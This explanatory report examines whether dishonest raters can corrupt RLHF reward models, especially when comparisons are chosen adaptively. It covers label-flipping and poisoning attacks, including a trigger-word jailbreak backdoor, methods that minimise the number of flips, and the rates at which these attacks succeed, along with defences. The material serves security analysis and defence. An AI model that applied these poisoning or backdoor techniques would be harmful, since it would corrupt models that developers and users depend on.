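# Can Dishonest Raters Exploit Adaptively Chosen Comparisons?

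## How do systems choose which comparisons to ask, and who might answer falsely?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between options. In each comparison, a person called the rater sees two options and says which is better. Chatbot developers rely on this method because people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one. Some developers draw the pairs at random. Others use earlier answers to choose the next pair, which saves labour but may give a dishonest rater a second way to do harm. A false answer can distort the learned preferences directly, and it can also change which comparison comes next.

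### How answers become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second reply, and that choice enters the dataset as a single bit.

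To turn many such bits into scores, most systems use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the rater picks A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and a gap of 0 gives an even chance. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the gap, so the probability stays the same.

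A reward model is a function that gives every option such a score. Fitting one means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If the score is a weighted sum of an option's features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features. If the current fit gives A its 73% chance, a rater who picks A pulls the score gap up by 0.27 (1 − 0.73), and a rater who picks B pulls it down by 0.73. A lie therefore changes the pull by exactly 1, whatever the starting probability. The feature difference multiplies this pull, so a lie has the strongest pull when the two options differ most. How far the fit moves also depends on how many other answers involve the same features.

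Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write replies, score the replies with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

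Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. It still defines an implicit reward, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, plus a term that cancels when comparing replies to the same prompt. False answers can corrupt this implicit reward just as they can corrupt an explicit one.

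### How the next comparison gets chosen

Random selection ignores raters' answers, so a rater cannot influence which comparison comes next. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline. Thirty language models each write a reply to a prompt, and the system draws two of the replies uniformly at random.

Adaptive selection usually works in rounds. As Xu, Parmar and colleagues define it in *COACT* (2026), the current model writes several replies to each prompt in a batch, a scoring function ranks the resulting pairs, a rater judges the top few, and the system updates on the answers. Selection rules differ mainly in the scoring function.

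The simplest method is to ask about the pair the model is least certain about, which in a preference problem is usually a near-tie. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, refine this by drawing a confidence interval around the predicted gap between the two options in each pair. In their illustration, one pair has a wide interval that lies wholly above zero, so the winner is already clear. Their rule selects another pair, whose interval is narrower but includes zero, because its winner is still in doubt.

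However, a prediction near 50% can mean either that the system has too little data or that people are split. Rules based on disagreement try to distinguish the two cases. The system keeps many reward models that all fit the answers so far, and asks about the pair on which their predictions differ most. If all the models predict an even split, their predictions don't differ, so the system chooses another pair. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a version at Google DeepMind with an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared language model. For each prompt, the system generates sixteen replies and picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble. On a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a passage, the least informative pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive"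 against "Neutral."

*AERO* (2026) also uses ensemble disagreement to decide whether to consult the costly rater at all. When the ensemble is confident enough, the system trains on the ensemble's prediction as a synthetic label. It also filters out pairs that look inherently ambiguous.

Experimental designs choose comparisons to estimate all the reward model's parameters together. Liu and colleagues explain that, in the linear case, the information in one comparison grows with the square of the feature difference and with p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair at 95%. A D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons that minimises the volume of the confidence region around the parameters, while a G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over all the pairs.

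These designs favor pairs with large feature differences, where a false answer shifts the estimates most, but honest answers to those pairs have just as much influence. To a first approximation, flipping one answer on a pair would move its predicted gap by an amount equal to the variance of that prediction. A G-optimal design therefore caps this effect, while a random draw can leave the estimate for some feature dependent on a single answer. In some of these designs, raters cannot influence which comparisons are asked, because certain D-optimal procedures, as Zhao and Jun note, fix their allocation in advance.

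Dueling bandits instead learn to favour the options that look best. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees feedback only on its pick. A dueling bandit picks two and sees only which one wins. Double Thompson sampling, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues test, draws two plausible sets of scores at random from its current beliefs and compares the top option under each. Its comparisons range widely at first and later concentrate on the favourites. Melikidze and colleagues also propose two rules that look for lopsided pairs. One rule pairs a probable best reply with a probable worst, and the other picks the pair with the largest score gap under optimistic assumptions.

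The effect of a dishonest answer depends on which pairs an adaptive system chooses. In a near-tie, an honest rater would give the same answer as the liar almost half the time, so the lie is hard to detect. In a lopsided pair, each lie contradicts a strong prediction, so it pushes the scores further from the truth but is easier to detect.

A looser kind of adaptivity arises even when nobody designs a selection rule. Asghari and colleagues describe three versions of RLHF. In offline RLHF, all the replies come from the starting model. In periodic RLHF, the developers retrain the model after a set number of comparisons, 25,600 in their experiments, and draw the next replies from the improved model. In online RLHF, the model changes after every batch of 64. Their online version still picks two of sixteen replies at random, but earlier answers have shaped the model that produces those replies.

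Repeated rounds like this are common for good reasons. The data chapter of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the need for comparisons of the current model's own output as one of two main challenges with preference data. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes comparing a reply from the latest version with one from the version before, and proves that always comparing against a fixed model can leave exploration inefficient for an exponentially long time. Xu and colleagues go further by using examples the rater has confirmed as prompts for writing new questions.

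Some systems choose the rater as well as the pair. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models that give each rater a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the gap between the two items' scores. A rater with a high β follows the scores closely, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative β consistently answers backwards. If the system sends more questions to raters with high estimated β, a rater who answers reliably at first could receive a larger share of later questions.

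### Careless, strategic and malicious raters

Many wrong answers involve no dishonesty. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot. In the data they examined, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can change what raters notice and reward, and that shared conditions can push many raters in the same direction. It treats this bias as plausible and testable, and proposes an audit. If it is right, careless errors don't reliably average out, and random noise is a poor model even of honest raters.

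A strategic rater answers falsely only when doing so raises their pay or serves their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who wants the final model to suit their taste. The comparisons are fixed, and the rater answers as if they had different preferences. In the worst case, one such rater among many can ruin the result of an existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. The rater exaggerates by changing how often they choose one option over another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters answer deterministically, so that they can misstate which option they prefer but not how strongly, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which they gain nothing by lying.

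A malicious rater wants to damage the learned reward or push it towards a chosen target, whatever the consequences for themselves. Worst-case guarantees against malicious raters also cover the other two kinds of rater, but they assume more hostility than most teams will meet.

The rater may also be an AI model. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model as the judge, and Asghari and colleagues simulate human choices with a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A biased judge's errors can recur across every answer it gives, so although it isn't lying, it resembles a single rater who does a very large share of the work. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how selection can stop such errors from cancelling out. Suppose a judge overrates long replies on some topics and underrates them on others, so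 that the two errors cancel over an ordinary sample. If the selection rule picks mostly questions on the first group of topics, the errors no longer cancel, and the bias reaches the learned reward. The choice of questions alone can therefore determine which errors matter, even when no one is hostile.

### What a dishonest rater can and cannot do

Any claim about the danger of false answers depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by these criteria. In one type, the clean-label attack, the attacker alters training examples but does not control their labels, whereas a dishonest rater controls only the labels.

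For raters, the threat model has to settle at least five things:

- **Share of answers.** One contractor among ten may supply a tenth of the data. An anonymous user of a public site may supply almost none, unless they open many accounts.
- **Knowledge of the selection rule.** NIST's white-box attacker knows the whole system, and a black-box attacker has minimal knowledge of it. Raters are usually nearer the second, although an adaptive question is itself a hint about where the system is unsure.
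- **Collusion.** If three raters answer each comparison and the majority wins, a lone liar mostly loses and two who coordinate always win.
- **Freedom to skip.** A rater who can pass on questions may wait for those where a lie does the most damage, and a tally of false answers won't show the waiting.
- **Goal.** Making the reward model generally worse is a different task from raising the score of one chosen option.

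The most important restriction on dishonest raters is that they can falsify only the comparisons the system shows them. Much of the poisoning literature assumes a stronger attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, is about an attacker who chooses which labels to flip in a finished dataset and can therefore search all the comparisons for the few that matter most.

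*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an adversary gains by choosing which training examples to corrupt. Under "malicious noise", the adversary can corrupt only a randomly selected fraction of the examples. Under "nasty noise", the adversary sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to corrupt. If the learner must cope with any distribution of examples, the two are essentially equivalent for efficient algorithms. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large, given a standard cryptographic assumption. For some problems, an efficient learner tolerates a given rate of malicious noise but fails at a hundredth of that rate under nasty noise. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for a natural class of algorithms in which two contradictory labels on the same example cancel out.

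These results concern yes-or-no classification, and neither adversary is quite a rater, because both can replace the whole example while a rater can change only the answer. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) points out that the malicious-noise adversary knows the examples so far but not those to come, which is also a rater's position. But in both papers, future examples come from a distribution that the adversary's earlier moves cannot affect. Adaptive selection removes that assumption, because it lets earlier answers influence later questions. It may also send raters the same comparisons an editor would have picked. The central question is whether this gives a dishonest rater much of the editor's advantage. The answer isn't obvious, because the selection rule still chooses the comparisons and honest raters influence it too.

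Some attackers fall outside the restriction. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an ordinary chatbot user who writes the prompts as well as voting on the replies. Such a user cannot dictate the text of a reply but has a lot of influence over what the comparison is about. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) describes an attacker who never answers anything and instead plants unlabelled items near the decision boundary, where an active learner will look for items to query. *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) had already warned that active learning adds weaknesses of its own in hostile settings and amplifies others. Planted items are an example of this problem, but they show what an attacker can do by controlling the question pool and provide little evidence about the power of false answers.

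### Two ways to count the cost

The difficulty of an attack can mean the number of false answers needed to reach a stated goal, or their share of all answers. These two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, a system with random selection might need 20,000 answers to learn well and be corrupted if 600 of them (3%) are false, while an adaptive system might need only 2,000 answers and be corrupted if 100 (5%) are false. Corrupting the adaptive system takes one-sixth as many false answers, but a larger share of the total. A contractor who answers 4% of the questions could therefore corrupt the random system but not the adaptive one, while a hired crew that can give only 200 false answers could corrupt the adaptive system but not the random one.

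The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. Count matters when the attacker pays for each answer or risks a ban with each one, while share matters when the attacker controls a fixed portion of the queue, however long it is. The effect of a real attack need not depend on share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents had similar effects on models whose training sets differed in size by a factor of more than 20. That study used pretraining text rather than comparisons, but its result is a reason not to report percentages alone.

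Asghari and colleagues report that their adaptive method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. If the same share of false answers corrupted both systems, it would take less than a tenth as many lies to corrupt the adaptive one, simply because it collects less than a tenth as many labels, even if nobody steered its questions. To isolate the effect of steering, an experiment has to hold the number of answers fixed. Where people and AI models divide the labelling, as in *AERO*, the share of false answers also needs a stated denominator. If a system uses 1,000 human answers and 9,000 synthetic ones, 100 lies from the human raters are 10% of the human answers and 1% of the training data.

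## How many false answers does it take to corrupt a reward model when the comparisons are fixed in advance?

In one experiment on a fixed dataset, falsifying 0.3% of the answers was enough to control how a reward model ranked a chosen reply. In others, falsifying 10% worked only about half the time. Much of the gap comes from differences in the attackers' goals and in how much freedom the researchers gave them. The attackers who needed the smallest share of false answers could pick any comparison in the dataset or write new ones, which an ordinary rater cannot do.

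### The minimum number of flips

A flip swaps the winner and the loser of a recorded comparison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out what flips do to DPO when the language model is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of a reply's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. As in the fitting of a linear reward model, one flip shifts the gradient of the training loss, the vector that steers each training step, by a fixed amount:

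β × (features of the preferred reply − features of the rejected reply)

where β is the constant that multiplies DPO's implicit reward. An attacker can therefore plan the whole attack beforehand. They pick target weights and calculate g, the gradient that the honest answers would produce at that target. Then they look for flips whose shifts add up to −g. With those flips in place, nothing pushes the model away from the target, and training settles there.

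Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but a lower bound is easy to compute. If feature vectors have length at most 1, one flip shifts the gradient g by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and |g| = 20, that is 100 flips. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so duplicating every comparison roughly doubles g and raises the bound to about 200. A larger dataset of the same kind therefore has a higher bound, but the bound remains about the same share of the comparisons.

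The number of flips needed also depends on whether the available flips push the model in similar directions. A hundred equally strong flips have a hundred times the effect of one if they all push the same way, but only ten times if their directions are all at right angles, because the combined effect then grows with the square root of the number of flips. The paper uses this to build certificates. Given a dataset, a target and a budget of K flips, a developer can sometimes prove that no choice of K flips will reach the target. Failure to obtain a certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

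The experiments in this paper mostly check the search algorithms. In one, the researchers hid a pattern of seven flips among 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. Both algorithms found all seven. But the researchers had built the target from those same seven flips, so we can learn little from this result about how many flips it would take to reach a goal someone cares about.

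### Why redundant data help the attacker

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) start from an attack that already works and look for one that has the same effect with fewer false answers. Their attacker is a rater who can see the whole dataset and flip any answer in it, but can't change the replies.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of n features and the dataset has N pairs. Let ζ₀ list the changes that the original attack makes to the answers, pair by pair. Any other list of changes ζ produces the same reward as long as

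Φζ = Φζ₀

where Φ is a table with one column per pair, holding the difference between the two replies' features. The attacker looks for the smallest ζ that satisfies this and keeps every answer probability between 0 and 1, which is a standard convex optimization problem.

The equation has n rows, one per feature, and N unknowns, one per pair. With 3,000 features and 100,000 pairs, there are at least 97,000 independent ways to rearrange the lies without affecting the reward. For example, if one flip raises the value of politeness and another lowers it by the same amount, the attacker can drop both. If three flips each shift the reward slightly in the same direction, and flipping a fourth pair would shift it three times as far, that one flip can replace all three. More pairs per feature give the attacker more ways to reduce the number of flips. Adding features to a fixed set of pairs cannot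 lower the minimum number of flips, because the attacker then has more equations to satisfy.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of false answers needed. On synthetic data, the lower bound and a practical upper estimate differed by a factor of three to four, and reductions in that number appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

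On real language models, the method reduced the number of flipped answers only modestly. The starting attack flipped 5% of the answers to make models write longer replies. The method cut the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, by 20–30% on one of about 161,000, and not at all on one with fewer training pairs than features. On the largest dataset, the attacks with fewer flips were also weaker. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, the number of flips fell by 30%, but the increase in reply length fell by half, from 55% to 27%. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed and that the attacker can adjust answer probabilities smoothly. Neither assumption held in these tests, so the bounds are best read as a warning about what a very well-informed attacker might do.

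### When the attacker writes the comparisons

Other theoretical work lets the attacker add new pairs to the clean ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can write replies with any feature difference. The best attack is then to add many copies of one well-designed pair.

Without clean data, about 3.6 × λ × |ω|² copies are enough to corrupt RLHF, where ω is the set of reward weights the attacker wants and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With clean data, the upper bounds for both RLHF and DPO grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this as showing that the number of new pairs an attacker needs grows with the dataset. That seems too strong, since an upper bound shows only that that many pairs are enough.

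Nika and colleagues also have a lower bound for DPO. It equals a term that grows with the square of the distance between the target model and the reference model where training starts, minus the number of clean pairs. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. But when the clean dataset is large and the target is only moderately far from the reference model, the lower bound is negative, so a developer can't learn anything from the comparison.

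### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The 0.3% figure comes from an attack on a single reply. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, took the reply that a clean reward model scored lowest and tried to make a poisoned model rank it above the others. One of their simple methods flips the comparisons whose losing reply most resembles the target. On a safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of them (roughly 90) gave 100% success. The reverse attack, which demoted the best reply, worked equally well.

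Wu and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the dataset, which draws on a limited set of prompts and replies, so many comparisons involve near-copies of the target. They ran this experiment only once because it needed so much computing. They also trained language models on poisoned rewards, this time with a randomly chosen target reply. The models gave that reply 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped, compared with less than 1% without an attack.

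Attacks were less effective in other domains. On Amazon product data, flipping 5% of the comparisons fully corrupted a neural reward model, while a linear one required 10%. In simulated robot control, flipping 10% gave the attacker about 90% success for one robot but only a little over 50% for two others. In all of these experiments, the attacker chose which pairs to flip.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) pursued the broader goal of making a model write longer replies without making it less safe. Their method takes the comparisons in which the shorter reply won, discards those where a flip would most disturb the safety ranking, and flips the remaining ones with the largest difference in length. With 5% of answers flipped this way, the model's reply was longer than the clean model's for 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when 5% were flipped "at random". At 1%, the method had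 no advantage over random flipping.

Wang and colleagues drew the random flips only from comparisons in which the shorter reply had won, so every flip served the goal of longer replies. The baseline is therefore a decent model of a rater who sees pairs in no particular order and lies only when it helps. Average length rose from 63 tokens to 74 with these flips and to 86 with the chosen ones, so choosing which comparisons to flip roughly doubled the effect of each lie.

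Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, gave the attacker control of the prompts. Their malicious rater writes harmful requests, adds a secret word such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful reply as better. The attacker wants a model that behaves well until someone types the word. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word from 73% to 42.5%. But the backdoor reached the final language model only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, or 3% when the attacker concentrated on one topic, so corrupting a reward model does not always corrupt the model trained on it.

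In this experiment, choosing which pairs to poison hardly mattered. Rando and Tramèr compared random poisoning with an "oracle" that picked the most harmful conversations. Random poisoning did more damage at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the oracle did more at 3%, and they tied at 5%. This is probably because the trigger makes almost any comparison useful to the attacker.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, also let the attacker write the replies. They used a language model to write plausible answers that praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, then added these as new comparisons to two public datasets: 3,500 pairs to the Stanford dataset (1%) and 2,000 to the smaller HH-RLHF (4.6%). The poisoned reward models scored the planted answer above the one people had originally preferred about 90% of the time on the Stanford dataset and 88% on HH-RLHF. Clean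 models already did so 65% and 22% of the time, so the attack added about 25 percentage points on the first and 66 on the second. This attacker could add comparisons to a public dataset, so the figures don't measure what a rater could do by answering falsely.

### Choosing pairs and being dealt them

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and only 2% of them serve the attacker's goal. Someone who can edit the finished dataset has 2,000 useful comparisons to choose from. A rater who is randomly assigned 5% of the comparisons answers 5,000, of which only about 100, or 0.1% of the dataset, are useful. If the attack needs 300 useful flips, or 0.3% of the dataset, the rater has to answer about 15,000 comparisons, or 15% of the dataset.

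More generally, if a rater answers a share s of the comparisons, and a share u of those are useful to falsify, the rater can usefully falsify a share s × u of the data. That share cannot exceed u, even if the rater answers every comparison.

The rater in this example still tells 300 lies, but must also answer about 14,700 other questions. An attack that needs few false answers can therefore still require a lot of access. The rater may also need more than 300 lies, because the editor can pick the 300 most effective of 2,000 flips, while the rater can only flip the comparisons they are given.

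Lying on the other questions as well wouldn't help the dishonest raters much. If they flipped 5% of all answers regardless of content, a pair that honest raters split 95 to 5 would instead split 90.5 to 9.5, so the preference would look weaker but the same reply would win.

How much the rater loses by not choosing the comparisons depends on u, the share of comparisons where a false answer serves the rater's goal. If the goal is to make the model prefer longer answers, u may be near a half, since one reply is nearly always shorter and is often the better one. The rater would then have to answer about 10% of the comparisons to give useful false answers on 5% of them. For a rater who writes their own prompts with a trigger, u is close to 1. If the goal is to promote one particular reply, u could be tiny.

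The attack needed only 0.3% of the answers, but these were the best ones to corrupt. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators produced their safety data, and that four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it, twenty times the share the attack needed. However, if only the 90 comparisons nearest the target were useful, those four would receive just five or six of them on average. The real number of useful comparisons is probably larger, because the dataset is so repetitive, and the four could then do more.

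In their robot-control and Atari game experiments, Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew and could change only part of the data, and found that success fell fairly slowly. Those attackers still chose the best flips within their part, which a rater could do only if they saw all of their questions before answering any.

Adaptive selection could change u, the useful share of a rater's questions. If a selection rule raised u from 2% to 20%, an attacker who controlled the same 5% of answers could give useful false answers on 1% of the data instead of 0.1%. A rule could also lower u by asking about things the attacker doesn't care about. Rules that look for near-ties give some reason for concern, because the filter in *RLHFPoison* keeps the quarter of comparisons in which a clean reward model scores the two responses most nearly equally. Such a rule would send raters more pairs of that kind,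 although only some would serve any particular goal.

### Defences for a finished dataset

Filtering out suspicious answers has worked poorly so far, and it can also remove honest answers to hard questions, since these can look like outliers. Wu and colleagues tried removing statistical outliers, removing the answers that the model fitted worst, and using a method based on differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one label. None made much difference to the 0.3% attack on the safety data. The privacy-based method did better on the Amazon data, cutting the success rate of a 10% promotion attack from 100% to about 60%. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 5% of answers with the highest training loss, the share of prompts with longer replies fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 12%.

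Changing how the data are collected seems more promising. Wu and colleagues recommend using many raters, each answering a small share of the comparisons, and taking a majority vote on each comparison. If three randomly assigned raters answer every comparison and 5% of the pool is malicious and coordinated, malicious raters will form a majority in only 0.7% of cases. If 2% of comparisons are useful to the attackers, they can then corrupt only 0.015% of the data, provided that the honest raters agree with one another. This requires three times as many answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the reward model and the language model also weakened their attack.

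In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Before training, Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest feature differences, where a flip could do the most damage, without trying to identify which answers are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can then move the model from the one that clean data would have produced. The limit holds only if K is at least the true number of flips.

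The test of trimming flipped 48,000 of 160,000 answers, a deliberately extreme 30%. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest differences, trimming reduced the divergence from the clean model from 0.155 to 0.018. Against flips aimed at a particular target, trimming with an added penalty on large changes did only 9% better than the penalty alone. With fewer flips, trimming can do more harm by discarding data than good by removing flips, so it may not suit a team worried about one or two dishonest raters. It also removes the comparisons with large feature differences that some experimental designs are meant to collect.

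## How can one false answer change the questions that follow?

When a system chooses questions based on earlier answers, a false answer can lead it to ask about the wrong part of the problem. Honest raters then answer questions that cannot correct the error. How much effort this saves an attacker depends on how far they want to move the estimate and whether the system ever returns to the question they answered falsely.

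### A worked illustration

This invented example is far simpler than any real reward model. Suppose a chatbot developer wants to know how much people value detail relative to clarity. Let w be the value of one extra unit of detail, measured in units of clarity. It lies between 0 and 1, and its true value is 0.30. In each comparison, a rater chooses between a reply with one extra unit of detail and a reply with x extra units of clarity. Choosing the detailed reply indicates that w is above x, and choosing the clearer one indicates that w is below x. For now, assume that every honest answer is correct.

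An efficient way to find w is to halve the remaining range with each question. After ten questions the range is 1/1,024 wide, or about 0.001. The table shows this search twice, once with all honest answers and once with only the first answer false.

| Question | x, all answers honest | Answer | x, first answer false | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | below | 0.5 | above (false) |
| 2 | 0.25 | above | 0.75 | below |
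| 3 | 0.375 | below | 0.625 | below |
| 4 | 0.3125 | below | 0.5625 | below |
| 5 | 0.2813 | above | 0.5313 | below |
| 6 | 0.2969 | above | 0.5156 | below |
| 7 | 0.3047 | below | 0.5078 | below |
| 8 | 0.3008 | below | 0.5039 | below |
| 9 | 0.2988 | above | 0.5020 | below |
| 10 | 0.2998 | above | 0.5010 | below |
| Final range | 0.2998 to 0.3008 | | 0.5000 to 0.5010 | |

The false answer rules out every value below 0.5, including the true one, and the system never tests that region again. The nine later answers are all true, and each moves the estimate closer to 0.5 because that is the closest remaining value to the truth.

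A single lie on any other question also leaves the estimate right beside that question's x. Since the range halves with each question, a lie on question k can shift the estimate by at most 1/2^k, which is 0.5 for the first question and about 0.001 for the tenth. The liar can't move the estimate wherever they want with one lie, though. To bring it to 0.70, they have to answer as if w were 0.70, which takes five false answers out of ten.

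Suppose instead that the system asks 1,000 questions with x drawn at random and picks the threshold that agrees with the most answers. About 200 of the questions fall between 0.30 and 0.50. To make 0.50 fit better than 0.30, the attacker has to falsify more than half of the answers to those questions, or about 101, whereas one false answer is enough in the halving search.

Much of that gap comes from the number of questions rather than from steering. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (Cao and Tsang, 2021) gives a similar example without any lies, in which locating a threshold to within 0.0001 takes about 10,000 random examples, but only about 13 questions if each one halves the remaining range. A teacher who already knows the threshold and can choose the examples needs only two, one on either side. An attacker who writes their own comparisons has something like this teacher's power,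 while a rater has to wait for the system to present comparisons.

### The same example with equal budgets

Asking each of the halving system's ten questions 99 times and taking the majority answer separates the effect of steering from the effect of asking fewer questions. The system then collects 990 answers, almost as many as the random system, and reversing one majority takes 50 false answers.

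| Where the attacker wants the estimate | False answers, halving | False answers, random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3125 | 50 | about 7 |
| 0.375 | 50 | about 38 |
| 0.50 | 50 | about 101 |
| 0.70 | 250 | about 201 |
| 0.75 | 100 | about 226 |

The hundredfold advantage has shrunk to a factor of two for the shift to 0.50, and it has reversed for the shift to 0.3125. Under random selection, the number of lies needed grows steadily with the distance, because the attacker has to outvote the honest answers along the way. In the halving search, it depends on how many questions the attacker must reverse. A shift to a point the search would have asked about anyway takes 50 lies, however large the shift is, so the two methods require the same number of lies at a shift of about 0.1. Adaptive selection can reduce the number of lies needed for large early errors and increase it for small late ones. A more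 precise target also takes more lies. An attacker who only wants a high estimate can get 0.75 with 100 lies, but one who insists on 0.70 needs 250.

Repeating questions is a standard response to honest mistakes. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a formula for the number of repeats. If honest raters err a quarter of the time, about 85 repeats of each question are enough for the majority answer to be right on all ten questions with 95% probability. This guarantee assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a group of liars who all answer the first question.

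Honest mistakes also change how many false answers an attack needs. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and 88% of honest answers are correct when x is 0.2 away from w. Honest raters then mostly agree on the question at 0.5, but many of the random questions between 0.30 and 0.50 are close calls, where honest mistakes reduce the number of false answers the attacker needs. The shift to 0.50 now takes an average of about 38 false answers with halving and 44 with random selection, so most of the attacker's remaining advantage is gone. The shift to 0.3125 takes about four with halving and one with random selection. But only 53% of honest answers are correct at x = 0.3125, and the majority would be wrong about a quarter of the time even without an attacker.

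The attacker's lies also have to come early. Fifty lies are only 5% of the 990 answers but just over half of the first 99. If the developer assigns questions to raters at random, a group of liars can expect to supply half of the first 99 answers only if it supplies about half of all the answers. The group needs about the same share in the random system, where it must answer 101 of the 200 useful questions. It can therefore tell fewer lies in the adaptive system, but it still has to supply about as large a share of the answers unless it can arrange to go first.

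An attacker who has to act before the questions are asked has an easier task if they can predict them, and anyone who knows the halving rule can predict that it starts at 0.5. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) considers an adversary who corrupts part of a pool of examples in advance and can effectively predict which ones the learner will query. An adversary who can corrupt 5% of 1,000 examples can make the first 50 queries all land on corrupted ones. Against such an adversary, active learning can save a lot of labels only when the corrupted fraction is small.

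### The pattern a lie leaves behind

In the halving search, the nine answers after the lie all point towards 0.5. If w were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. Such a run is suspicious but not conclusive, because some true values are just above 0.5. A developer who estimated 1,000 such weights would see about two of these runs without any lies. Asking a different rater the first question would usually show whether the original answer was false.

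A learner can also use the pattern directly. If the learner allows for a 5% chance of error in each answer, the ten answers in the table imply odds of about 25 to 1 that the first was false. The attack still does some damage, because the other nine questions provide no information about how far below 0.5 w is. Late lies are harder to spot, since a false answer to the eighth question leaves only two answers pointing the same way, which happens by chance a quarter of the time, though the shift it causes is also tiny.

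Researchers have studied the same problem in computerised adaptive tests, which give a student harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes could lead a test to considerably underestimate able students, even with 45 questions. These students' ability estimates dropped at first and then climbed until the test ended. Lucky early guesses raised weak students' estimates by much less. A plausible reason is that standard scoring models allow for lucky guesses but not for careless slips. When Rulison and Loken used a model that allows for both, along with weaker starting assumptions about ability, the estimates recovered faster.

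Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, describe how early irregular answers lead to one badly chosen question after another. Their method gives more weight to answers on questions that match the student's ability. In simulations, it improved the estimates both for students who answered irregularly and for those who answered normally.

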